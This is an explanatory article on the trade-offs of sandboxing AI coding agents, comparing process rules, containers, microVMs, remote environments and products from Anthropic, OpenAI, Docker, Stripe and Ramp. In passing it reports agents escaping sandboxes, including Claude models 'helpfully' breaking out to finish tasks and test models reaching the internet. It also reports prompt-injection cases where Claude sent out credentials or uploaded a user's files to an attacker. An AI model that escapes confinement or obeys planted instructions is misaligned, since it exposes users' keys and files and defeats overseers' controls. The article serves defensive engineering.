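# The costs of sandboxing AI coding agents: latency, price, offline work and developer resistance

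## How a coding agent works and where it can be confined

A coding agent is a large language model working inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands until it finishes a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that an unrestricted agent can do whatever its user can do on the machine. One wrong command from such an agent can delete a folder of work or send a password file to a stranger.

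A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and processes the agent's commands can reach, which limits the damage they can do. It also takes time to start and effort to set up. Some sandboxes cost money or need a network connection, and many developers avoid them or switch them off. The severity of these drawbacks depends on how the agent works and which parts of it run inside the sandbox.

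### One bug fix, step by step

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, divides agents this way and counts the loop, the tools, the context and the safety controls as harness. The model only produces text, so when it needs to see a file, the harness has to open the file and pass on the contents.

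Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test in the login code. The harness first assembles a prompt that contains, in order, general instructions and the list of available tools, then a description of the sandbox and its rules, the current folder, and finally the developer's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message or a tool call, a request for one action such as running the tests. If it returns a call to run the tests, the harness runs them, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again.

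The prompt now contains the error message, and the model may call a tool to read the file where the error arose, then to edit the code, then to run the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a typical sequence for a small bug: read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, fix an error reported by the style checker, and run the tests once more. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

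A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, so any overhead a sandbox adds to each call can be repeated hundreds of times. Changing sandbox settings can also affect the price of running the model. Model providers reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of a prompt, and Bolin lists a change of sandbox configuration among the things that can prevent this reuse. Codex avoids the problem by appending a note about the new settings and leaving the old note in place.

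The loop runs across as many as three places. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre. The harness runs where the developer started it or where a cloud service hosts it. The commands run on the same computer as the harness or on a different one. When a developer uses Codex on a laptop, the harness and commands both run on the laptop, and only the model runs elsewhere. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud services in which the harness and its commands share a small virtual machine in a data centre, while the model runs in a separate service. A developer can also keep the harness on the laptop and run the commands on a remote computer.

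Running an agent locally rarely means that the code stays on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code sends prompts and the files Claude reads to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

### From process rules to virtual machines

The kinds of isolation differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program opens files, uses the network and starts other programs by sending the kernel requests known as system calls. The table lists the kinds of isolation roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest.

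| Kind of isolation | Examples | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | Seatbelt (macOS); Landlock, bubblewrap (Linux) | The kernel, the installed programs and every file that the rules leave open |
| Container | Docker container | The kernel, plus any mounted folder |
| Container with an intercepting kernel | gVisor | A narrow set of calls to the kernel, plus any mounted folder |
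| MicroVM | Firecracker, Docker Sandboxes | Physical hardware, plus any mounted folder |
| Full virtual machine | Claude Cowork's desktop machine | Physical hardware, plus any mounted folder |

Process rules let a command run in place while the kernel refuses some of its requests. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS. For Linux, OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells users to install bubblewrap, which gives a process a limited view of the machine. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described an earlier setup that used Landlock for files and a system-call filter for the network. The rules also apply to every process a command starts, so a test runner cannot escape them by launching a script. Wiesen writes that, by default, Codex can read files almost anywhere and write inside the project folder, but cannot use the network. Windows had no ready equivalent, so OpenAI built one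 from extra user accounts and firewall rules.

Under all such rules, the confined program still makes system calls to the kernel that enforces them, so a single flaw in that kernel can let the program compromise the host. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes such a program as "one system call away from host compromise".

A container gives a group of processes its own files and process list, but it still uses the host's kernel. The host's folders are absent unless someone mounts them (makes them appear inside the container). gVisor adds its own kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself. For example, when a confined process requests its process number, gVisor looks the number up in a private table without calling the host. To escape, an attacker would have to defeat both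 gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code. However, programs inside the container can't use kernel features that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper proposing a lighter Linux sandbox, cites reduced speed and compatibility in build tools as drawbacks of gVisor.

Virtual machines go further and boot a separate kernel on virtual hardware, controlled by a program called a hypervisor. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to start fast. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, and E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use microVMs (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). According to Wu and colleagues, this is because one host serves agents from many customers, and a shared kernel doesn't isolate them well enough.

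A full virtual machine runs a more complete operating system and has more overhead. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic chose one for the first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because users who do not program cannot judge whether a command is safe. OpenAI considered a disposable virtual machine for Codex on Windows but rejected it. Wiesen argues that Codex has to work on the developer's actual code and tools, and that a disposable machine would need set-up and a bridge to the host before Codex could use either.

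This ranking is approximate. Prasakis puts microVMs and full virtual machines in the same class because both have their own kernel and a full virtual machine is not obviously harder to escape. He considers containers weaker than microVMs, but declines to rank Seatbelt against microVMs without first settling which attacks matter. Security also depends on the components around the boundary. Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and system-call filters in its products held up, but a network proxy it built itself failed.

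### Strong is not the same as far away

The strength of a sandbox's boundary is separate from its location. Docker sells a product in which the same command can start a microVM on the developer's laptop or on Docker's servers, and Docker's *Sandboxes* advertises the same boundary in both places. However, a local sandbox can mount the developer's folders and use the laptop's graphics card. A cloud sandbox can do neither, according to Docker's *Compare local and cloud sandboxes*, so the developer has to copy files across or clone the repository. The cloud sandbox also expires after a set time, and Docker charges for the computing.

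In the reverse case, the agent runs code in a remote container. Claude runs code for users of the claude.ai website in a gVisor container on Anthropic's infrastructure, with no access to their files. Anthropic's concern there is protecting its own systems and other customers. A stronger sandbox is harder to escape, but its location determines whose machine the agent reaches if it gets out.

A strongly isolated sandbox can still expose the host through the files it shares. A local microVM from Docker normally mounts the project folder for reading and writing, so the agent's edits appear on the host at once. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that some of those files, such as scripts that Git runs on every commit, may later execute on the host during the developer's ordinary work. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and the developer then fetches and reviews its changes.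 The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files that Git ignores. A separate proxy on the host keeps the model provider's key out of the sandbox by adding it to outgoing requests.

### The whole harness inside, or only the commands

A developer who has chosen a sandbox must still decide what to put in it. Chase (2026) describes this choice for containers and virtual machines in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*.

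When the whole harness runs inside the sandbox, it can edit files directly, and the set-up resembles working on a laptop. But the harness needs a key to call the model. Without a proxy like Docker's, that key sits in the same sandbox as the code the model writes, where it can be stolen through a planted instruction. Permissions also become coarse. Chase quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that if the agent is allowed to fetch web pages, so is every script it generates.

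The alternative is to keep the harness outside the sandbox and have it call the sandbox as a tool. Code in the sandbox then can't reach the keys, the conversation survives if the sandbox crashes, and the developer pays for the sandbox only while code is running. But each command sent to a remote sandbox requires a network round trip.

Anthropic has tried both arrangements. It first built Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, with everything in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when a container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could hardly investigate because the container often held customers' data. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now treats a failed container as a failed tool call and can start another, and sessions that run no commands no longer wait for a container. Anthropic made the same change to Claude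 Cowork after start-up failures in the virtual machine had left users with an agent that could not respond.

That is one company's experience, and running the harness outside the sandbox carries its own risk. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. Anthropic concedes that a command can run unconfined if a planted instruction is persuasive or a tired user approves a permission prompt. In Cowork, the virtual machine still enforces the limits on the agent's code, wherever the agent loop runs. I hesitate to call either layout safer in general, because safety depends largely on whether anything outside the boundary can waive it.

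The same choice comes up on the developer's own machine, where it is easier to miss because turning on a sandbox may not confine the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-editing tools run outside the sandbox, as do hooks (scripts that fire automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (separate programs that supply the agent with extra tools). Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox also doesn't cover MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits. Anthropic considers the shell-only sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary.

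### What the boundary is for

Isolation guards against mistakes, such as a model misreading a situation and deleting the wrong files. It also guards against text planted in a web page or README file that the model follows as instructions, and against the theft of passwords and keys, which is often the attacker's goal. Anthropic holds that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A manipulated agent can send out any key it can read if the network is open, and it can tamper with the system to escape the network limits if its file access is unrestricted.

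An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company does not leave this to the model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid a request for the employee's cloud credentials among routine set-up steps. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Hiding the credentials file or restricting which outside addresses the sandbox may contact, known as egress control, would have stopped the theft.

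Even with such rules, data can leave through any address they allow, and altered code can leave through any folder the agent may write to. The sandbox itself can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left a sandbox, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*). In September, another OpenAI agent got online from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Anthropic had three cases of its own, which ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes to misconfiguration.

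The Hugging Face test prompted models to attempt advanced attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, so it is poor evidence of how often an agent would escape during routine work such as fixing a login test. Anthropic says its staff have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, which is closer to everyday work. Sandboxes lower the risk, but their developers do not claim to eliminate it.

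Developers take three approaches to confining agents. Some move the agent's commands, and often the harness too, to a remote environment, away from their own files and keys. Others keep the work on their own computer in a local sandbox, which can range from Seatbelt rules to a microVM. The rest use no sandbox and either rely on permission prompts or automatic review, or turn on bypass mode, which lets the agent act without asking. The three groups disagree about how much delay isolation adds, what it costs, whether work can continue without a network connection, and whether developers will use the protection.

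## The case for remote environments

A remote environment holds none of the developer's own files or keys, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder there destroys only a disposable copy. The payments company Stripe runs a fleet of coding agents in remote environments for its engineers. Stripe's *Minions* argues that full autonomy requires keeping the agent away from sensitive machines, "especially with a human's personal credentials".

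A sandbox on the laptop can also hide files and keys, so supporters of remote environments point to scale as well. Agents that share one laptop can interfere with each other's changes and waste model calls sorting out the conflicts. Containers and Git worktrees (extra working copies of one repository) help, but Stripe considers them hard to combine. Wu and colleagues, academic researchers who don't sell hosting, add that users of hosted agents can start many tasks at once and let each run for hours. They call this impractical on a laptop, which would have to stay online throughout.

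Supporters also value a known starting state, because an agent on a fresh machine does not inherit a half-finished installation from earlier work. This is a weaker argument for remote environments, since a local sandbox can offer the same. Docker, for example, sells its sandboxes with "kits", files that list an agent's tools, credentials and network rules so that it starts the same way each time. An organisation can also log and limit remote agents in one place instead of managing every laptop.

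### A remote session from start to finish

If the developer with the failing login test uses Claude Code on the web, the cloud version of Anthropic's agent, Anthropic creates a new virtual machine for the session, with roughly four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and common programming tools. The machine downloads the project's code and history from GitHub, then runs a set-up script that installs anything else the project needs. If the script finishes within about five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk. Sessions over the next week or so start from that snapshot and skip the script. The snapshot doesn't include running programs, so a session that needs a database has to restart it.

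The clone comes from GitHub, so it lacks unpushed commits and edits in progress, as well as any tools and settings that exist only on the developer's laptop. Claude Code can also upload the local repository, including uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks, but not untracked files. On macOS and Linux, the upload also omits uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys. This protects the developer's secrets, but a login test that reads a database password from such a file may fail until the developer supplies the password another way.

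The test may also need other services. The machine comes with the databases PostgreSQL and Redis and can run more services in Docker containers. Services reachable only from inside the company's network are harder to provide. One solution is to move the whole environment into that network, but that creates other problems.

The session must also reach GitHub without holding the developer's real access token. Git inside the machine uses a substitute credential with limited scope. A proxy outside the machine checks the substitute, replaces it with the real token and forwards the request. Anthropic handles keys for other services in a similar way. The developer stores a key and names the web addresses it is for, and the proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the machine. Code in the session therefore cannot copy the key, but it can still send requests that the proxy will authenticate,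 so a manipulated agent could misuse the service while the session lasts.

The proxy restricts pushes less than Anthropic once suggested. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gave the example of the proxy checking that the agent pushes only to its configured branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions but does not limit which branches the agent can update, so a team that wants to protect its main branch has to set a rule on GitHub.

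By default, a new environment can reach package registries and a long list of well-known domains. The list includes every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage, so a team worried about stolen code would need to write a shorter list.

Claude then edits and tests as it would on a laptop. The developer can watch and send corrections, or close the laptop and leave the session running. The developer cannot open a shell on the remote machine and has to ask Claude to run any command. According to Anthropic, Claude pushes its branch to GitHub when it reaches a stopping point. The developer reads the changes, comments on them and can open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the branch and merge it.

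A developer watching an agent on a laptop can stop it at its first mistake, but one who checks on a remote agent later may find hours of work built on a misunderstanding. Anthropic suggests agreeing on a plan with Claude locally before sending the work to the cloud. The developer can also pull the session into a local terminal and finish the job there. After the pull request opens, Claude can watch it and respond to failed tests and reviewers' comments.

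None of this reduces the amount of code people have to review. The financial technology company Ramp built a remote agent called Inspect for its own staff, and Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* reports that Ramp's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Automated review is one response, and OpenAI reports that Ramp engineers who used to wait hours for a first review now get substantive comments from Codex in minutes. But OpenAI sells Codex, and faster first comments don't show that humans approve changes any sooner.

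After a few minutes without activity, Anthropic pauses the machine and keeps its files. The developer's next message resumes it. If Anthropic has since reclaimed the machine, reopening the session creates a new machine.

### Services on the market in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Docker all sell remote environments, so their accounts of the benefits are partly advertising. Claude Code on the web and OpenAI's Codex in the cloud are complete services that take a task and return code for review. Şahin, an engineer at Upstash, another infrastructure vendor, writes in *How to Build a Background Coding Agent* that Codex runs each task in its own cloud sandbox with the repository already loaded. Şahin calls the sandbox the smallest part of the systems behind such services.

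Cloudflare Sandboxes are a component for companies that build their own agents. A customer's program requests a sandbox by name, and Cloudflare starts it or wakes it from sleep. Cloudflare also uses a proxy to keep credentials outside the sandbox, but here the customer programs the proxy. For each outside address, the customer can write a short function that adds the right key to a request and applies any other rules.

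In April 2026, Cloudflare also announced snapshots, which save a sandbox's state and restore it when the agent resumes. They are meant to let customers shut down a sandbox between tasks, so they don't pay for idle time, without having to wait for the repository to clone and its packages to install again.

Docker entered this market in August. The first release of its cloud service supported agents including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Copilot and Gemini CLI (Docker, 2026). A developer who already uses Docker's sbx command for local sandboxes only has to add the option --cloud to run one in the cloud. According to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*, the developer can disconnect while the agent works, and stopping the sandbox saves its memory and files and pauses the charge for computing.

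By default, Docker stops a sandbox after one hour, or deletes it if it cannot be resumed. The developer can extend the limit to at most 24 hours from creation.

InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) presents the service as a single way of working on a laptop and in the cloud, but each place has its own key store and network rules. The `sbx move` command copies a sandbox's files from one to the other, but Docker warns that it leaves behind running programs, network rules and any project folder mounted in the local sandbox. Docker also documents a fault in its cloud sandboxes that can cause a command sent to a container inside the sandbox to read or change the virtual machine's files by mistake and still report success, which could mislead an agent that is checking its own work.

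Docker's cloud service does little yet for an organisation that wants to control its agents centrally. Docker says the first release is for individual use and has no shared workspaces or team ownership. It also says administrators can set central policies for local sandboxes across developers' machines, but only with a separate paid subscription.

Anthropic offers more control over its cloud sessions. An organisation's owner can create a shared environment with fixed network rules and a set-up script. By default, each commit Claude makes in a cloud session links to the transcript, so a reviewer can trace the change to its session. But members can also create personal environments, and administrators cannot impose one list of permitted addresses on all of them.

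### Agent fleets at Stripe and Ramp

Before Stripe had coding agents, its engineers already wrote most of their code on remote machines called devboxes. Each devbox is a rented Amazon server that holds Stripe's code and runs the services under development. Some engineers had half a dozen running at a time, one for each task. Stripe later put its agents, called Minions, on devboxes too.

The first part of Stripe's *Minions* describes a typical run, which begins with a Slack message and ends with a pull request that has passed its automated tests. Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes with repositories cloned and caches filled, so a new one is ready within about 10 seconds. A Minion runs quick style checks before it pushes its code, and it can go through the full test process at most twice because each round takes time and money. If tests still fail after the second round, a person takes over.

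The devboxes have no access to production services or customer data, and their internet access is restricted, so Stripe lets Minions run without permission prompts. Stripe also runs a central server with nearly 500 tools for its internal systems and outside services, of which Minions get a small selection by default. A separate control framework blocks destructive uses of the tools. This setup comes much closer to the promise of central control than Docker's first cloud release did.

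Minions now account for more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, a figure InfoQ (2026) also reported in March, up from 1,000 in an earlier count. People review all of these changes but write none of the code. Minions are only a small part of Stripe's use of AI. Stripe's *Developer keynote* puts the number of pull requests created with AI coding assistants in March at over 57,000. At 1,300 a week, Minions would produce roughly a tenth of that in a month. Much of the other work was probably also done on devboxes, but with an engineer directing the agent.

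Ramp chose a remote design partly to reach people who are not engineers. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026) reports that local agents needed a development environment on each user's computer and did not connect easily to Ramp's internal tools. Workman works in marketing at Modal, which rents sandboxes to Ramp. Ramp's team also believed that nobody would adopt a background agent that was slower or less capable than a local one.

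Each Inspect session therefore gets a complete development environment, with the databases and other services an engineer would run locally. The agent can open the application in a browser and take screenshots to check its changes. Providing the full environment addresses the objection about missing services, but Ramp has to keep it up to date. Every 30 minutes, an automated job clones the repositories, installs their dependencies, runs the first builds and saves a snapshot. A new session starts from the latest snapshot and begins work within a few seconds. The harness runs in the same sandbox as the services, so its commands don't cross a network.

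Inspect's share of Ramp's merged pull requests has grown quickly. In January, InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) put it at about 30% in the main repositories. Workman put it at roughly half in February, and Linear's later account gives 75%. Workman sometimes says that Inspect "writes" pull requests and sometimes that it "starts" them, which may not mean the same thing. Modal and Linear both supply Ramp and have an interest in presenting Inspect as a success.

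According to Workman, Ramp did not require anyone to use Inspect, so the growth is decent evidence that developers will accept a remote agent if it starts quickly and has the tools they need. It is poor evidence that running remotely made the agent more useful, because Inspect can also read Ramp's logs and product plans, and staff can start it from Slack. None of these accounts compares it with an agent on a laptop that has the same access.

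Other companies may struggle to copy these results. Khare and Bichard, who work for the environment vendor Ona, point out that Stripe had spent years on its devboxes and that Ramp had built its own system for refreshing snapshots. Most organisations have neither. Ona benefits if customers decide such a system is too hard to build, but Stripe's and Ramp's own descriptions support their point.

LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to language models, also built its own remote agent. It had considered Cursor's and Anthropic's services but wanted lasting memory and the freedom to change models and harnesses. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a fresh sandbox for each session, as Ramp's does. LiteLLM later moved the harness out of the sandbox, as Anthropic did with Managed Agents.

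### Where the code is held

A cloud session puts the whole repository, and everything the agent builds from it, on another company's computer. Claude Code also sends code to the model provider when it runs on a laptop, but only the files it reads. Cloud sessions are unavailable to Anthropic customers that have a Zero Data Retention arrangement, use its configuration for HIPAA (the US health-privacy law), or manage their own encryption keys.

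Anthropic lets customers who are concerned about where their code is kept host sessions themselves. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, the customer installs a program called a runner inside its own network. The runner fetches work from Anthropic's servers, clones the repository and starts Claude Code on the customer's machine. The runner initiates all the connections, so Anthropic never connects into the network. The repository, the build output and any secrets stay on the customer's machines.

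Even with self-hosting, prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript. This happens even if the customer sends its model requests through Amazon's or Google's cloud. A tool result can include the text of any file the agent opens. Self-hosting is also unavailable to Zero Data Retention and HIPAA customers, two of the groups excluded from the hosted service.

The feature is in public beta, and customers with access have to build the machine image and operate the fleet. Anthropic says its hosted environments are better for most teams, but recommends self-hosting to those whose network, tooling or compliance rules require it.

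Self-hosting lets an agent reach databases and other services inside the company, including those that the login test could not reach from Anthropic's data centre. But it also gives up some of the separation that made a remote environment attractive. A manipulated agent may be able to reach the same systems, so the company has to decide which of them to open. Stripe chose to put its devboxes in a test environment.

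## The case for sandboxes on the developer's own machine

A developer's laptop already holds most of what a remote environment has to copy or rebuild: the code, including uncommitted edits, the installed tools, and the password file that a login test needs. A local sandbox lets the agent use these where they are while limiting what it can do to the rest of the machine.

The agent's commands run on the same machine as the code, so they don't cross a network, although the model's replies still do. The developer can keep the project open in an editor and see each change as the agent makes it, which helps to catch misunderstandings early. No hosting company holds a copy of the whole repository. Docker doesn't charge by usage for computing in its local sandboxes. These sandboxes can also use the laptop's graphics card, display and USB devices.

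Rules on a process keep nearly all these advantages. A microVM gives up some of them in return for a separate kernel.

### Operating-system rules

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the developer turns it on by typing `/sandbox`. If Claude then runs the login test, the harness starts the test under the sandbox's rules, which the kernel enforces. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can by default read almost any file but write only in the project folder and its subfolders. If the test tries to change the shell's start-up file in the developer's home folder, the kernel blocks the change.

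The test can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. If the test tries to download a package, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of approved domains. If the site is not on the list, Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse, allow it once or approve it permanently. An organisation can instead have Claude Code block every site that is not on its list.

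In the more convenient of Claude Code's two sandbox modes, commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a permission prompt. If a command fails because of those limits, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, but only with the developer's approval. A setting can disable these retries.

Codex applies similar file rules but starts with the network switched off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the internet or edits files outside the project. The developer can also turn the network on for all commands, which then have unrestricted network access unless the developer separately enables Codex's proxy and lists the permitted domains. Newer versions have named profiles that set file and network rules together, as OpenAI's *Permissions* describes.

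These sandboxes need little preparation. Seatbelt comes with macOS. On Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile that lets bubblewrap work. OpenAI calls Codex's version the "default low-friction mode for local work".

The defaults favour convenience in other ways too. A manipulated agent can still send any credentials it can read to an approved site that accepts uploads. The developer has to write a rule to hide the home folder from Claude Code's commands while leaving the project readable. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this to reach an unapproved site.

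Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, which Anthropic suggests running outside it, and Watchman, which tells other programs when files change. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands unsandboxed. A company that depends on the sandbox has to change that setting.

The best-known figure in favour of these sandboxes comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic gave no sample size, time period or breakdown by task, and its staff may not be typical of its customers.

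The 84% figure also counts prompts, not harm avoided. Claude Code can approve sandboxed commands automatically, so prompts would fall even if the sandbox never stopped a dangerous action. Fewer prompts could plausibly improve safety if developers read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure does not measure that.

### A microVM that shares the project folder

Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the laptop. The developer opens a terminal in the project folder and types `sbx run claude`. Docker starts a microVM with its own Linux kernel, mounts the folder and launches Claude Code inside. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the folder appears at the same path as on the host, so a file path in an error message refers to the same file in both.

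The rest of the home folder is absent, apart from a shared store of agent skills (reusable instructions), which is read-only by default. All outgoing TCP connections, including ordinary web traffic, pass through a proxy on the host that checks each destination against the network rules.

The microVM also has its own Docker engine, so the agent can build and run containers without touching those on the host. Because the virtual machine already isolates the agent, Docker starts Codex with Codex's own sandbox and permission prompts turned off, as the commands in Docker's *Usage* indicate. Installed packages remain until the developer deletes the sandbox, even if they stop it first.

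This separation removes part of the advantage of working locally. If the agent starts a web server inside the microVM, the developer's browser can't reach it until the developer publishes the server's port, the number that identifies it on the network. The login test also fails to connect if it looks for a database on the laptop at the usual local address. Docker's *Troubleshooting* directs developers to a separate procedure for reaching services on the host.

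After surveying developers about sandbox problems, Prasakis designed SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, to remove some of this friction. The command `sclaude` starts a new microVM, mounts the current folder and opens Claude Code. If the developer has already logged in to Claude Code on the Mac, SideKernel asks permission to reuse that login. A proxy on the host adds the credentials to Claude's requests.

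When a server opens a port inside the microVM, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. Claude can use the `sk-drop` command to request a file from outside the project, and the developer approves the transfer in a Mac dialog. Another command cuts off all internet access except Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to keep working. Each launch uses a fresh virtual machine, but the developer can type `save` to keep newly installed packages for later sessions.

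Prasakis accepts some risk in exchange. A malicious agent could use the automatic ports to expose a harmful service on the Mac, and it can read or destroy anything in the mounted folder. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

### Five local microVMs compared

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes that run microVMs on a Mac and offer a terminal for coding agents. He had planned to include VibeBox but could not get it to work on either of two Macs. Each of the 23 tests checks whether a sandbox has a built-in way to do something, such as keep an installed package after a restart or block internet access.

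| Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox | Shuru | SmolVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing (9) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Networking (5) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set-up (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker had the same total score. Only Docker logged the sites a sandbox contacts, while SideKernel was the one tool that could not restrict access to a list of sites chosen by the developer. SideKernel did better on file sharing because it let developers paste images into Claude and copy text out. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM lost more points on set-up than on file sharing or networking. None comes with Claude Code installed, and all three require the developer to choose ports before starting the sandbox.

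In tests, none of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when a file in the shared folder changed on the host. The programs could still read the new contents, but a test runner that waits for notifications would not rerun when the developer edits code. The file watcher Watchman also fails in Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who rely on automatic reruns may have trouble with either kind of local sandbox.

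Prasakis built one of the two joint winners and wrote the tests, and he acknowledges the bias. To limit it, he fixed the pass criteria in advance and did not score how easy a feature was to use. His scoring still has a flaw, although it favours his competitors. The written definition of the test for bringing in an outside file rules out commands typed on the host, but he passed Docker, Microsandbox and SmolVM, which all need such a command. Under that definition, Docker would have scored 18.

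Docker's current features might raise its score again, because Docker now describes ways to do two of the four things it failed at: copying text to the host's clipboard and, with an optional setting, pasting images.

The totals also give every test equal weight, so pasting a screenshot counts as much as blocking the internet. The tests cover useful features but don't measure how hard the sandbox is to escape. They suggest that a developer can run a microVM on a laptop and keep most of the conveniences of local work, but that several products still leave much of the set-up to the developer.

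### Lessons from Claude Cowork

Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork shows the problems of shipping a local virtual machine to ordinary users. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. The only host files it could see were those in the folder the user had chosen and in Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The design was attractive for security because no process outside the virtual machine could let the agent bypass its limits.

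Cowork also became unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host. The company considers the loss of security minimal, since the agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic also had to move local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and could break when Anthropic updated it. Some also needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. The servers now run on the host like other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Docker also runs local MCP servers on the host when they are connected through its gateway. In both products, a tool on the host can therefore give the agent access that the virtual machine would otherwise deny.

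Corporate customers raised a different problem. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. That software detects Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The software company VirtusLab compared 19 local sandboxes and called auditing their biggest gap. It found that only one, Leash, records all file and network activity without extra set-up.

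Cowork also had a flaw in its network rules. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's API. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token. SideKernel's internet cut-off also leaves Anthropic's API reachable, so it would need a similar check to stop this attack.

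### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

Prime Radiant, which makes tools for coding agents, released three prototypes in November 2026 that also separate the agent from its commands. The agent runs on the developer's Mac and sends each command to a server on the same computer, which runs it in a Linux sandbox. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls these sandboxes external because they are outside the agent.

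The simplest prototype emulates a PC inside Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript. The second uses Apple's container software, and the third uses the virtual-machine program QEMU through a Microsoft tool called Quicksand. All three accept the same requests, so the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can work with any of them.

To use the simplest one, the developer starts the sandbox in the project folder and then starts Pi with its built-in tools switched off. Pi's replacement tools send both commands and file edits to the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file edits. The developer chooses which folders the sandbox can see and whether it can change them.

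The network is off by default. The developer can add a proxy that allows only listed sites and can also insert API keys without revealing them to the agent. A web page shows the sandbox's network requests and lets the developer change the rules.

Willison argues for keeping the agent outside because it then can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because the boundary is easier to audit. He also wants protection that works with cheaper models and models that run on the laptop, which he considers more prone to mistakes and easier to manipulate. Claude Code and Codex can use a model to review risky actions, but those checks are specific to each product and depend on the reviewing model's judgement. A sandbox applies the same limits whichever model is in use.

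However, the harness still has the developer's full access to the laptop. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run in Claude Code before the developer agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, a repository that a developer downloaded to review could contain a settings file with a hook script. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the script before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

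Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the harness wait for the developer's consent before processing such files. An external sandbox would not have contained that script, because the harness ran it on the host. A microVM that held the whole agent would have limited the damage to whatever the microVM could reach. The choice between the two layouts depends partly on whether the developer trusts the harness more than the code the model writes.

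### Weak boundaries, exposed projects and small laptops

Critics of local sandboxes can first object that Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the developer's own files. A remote environment holds none of those files.

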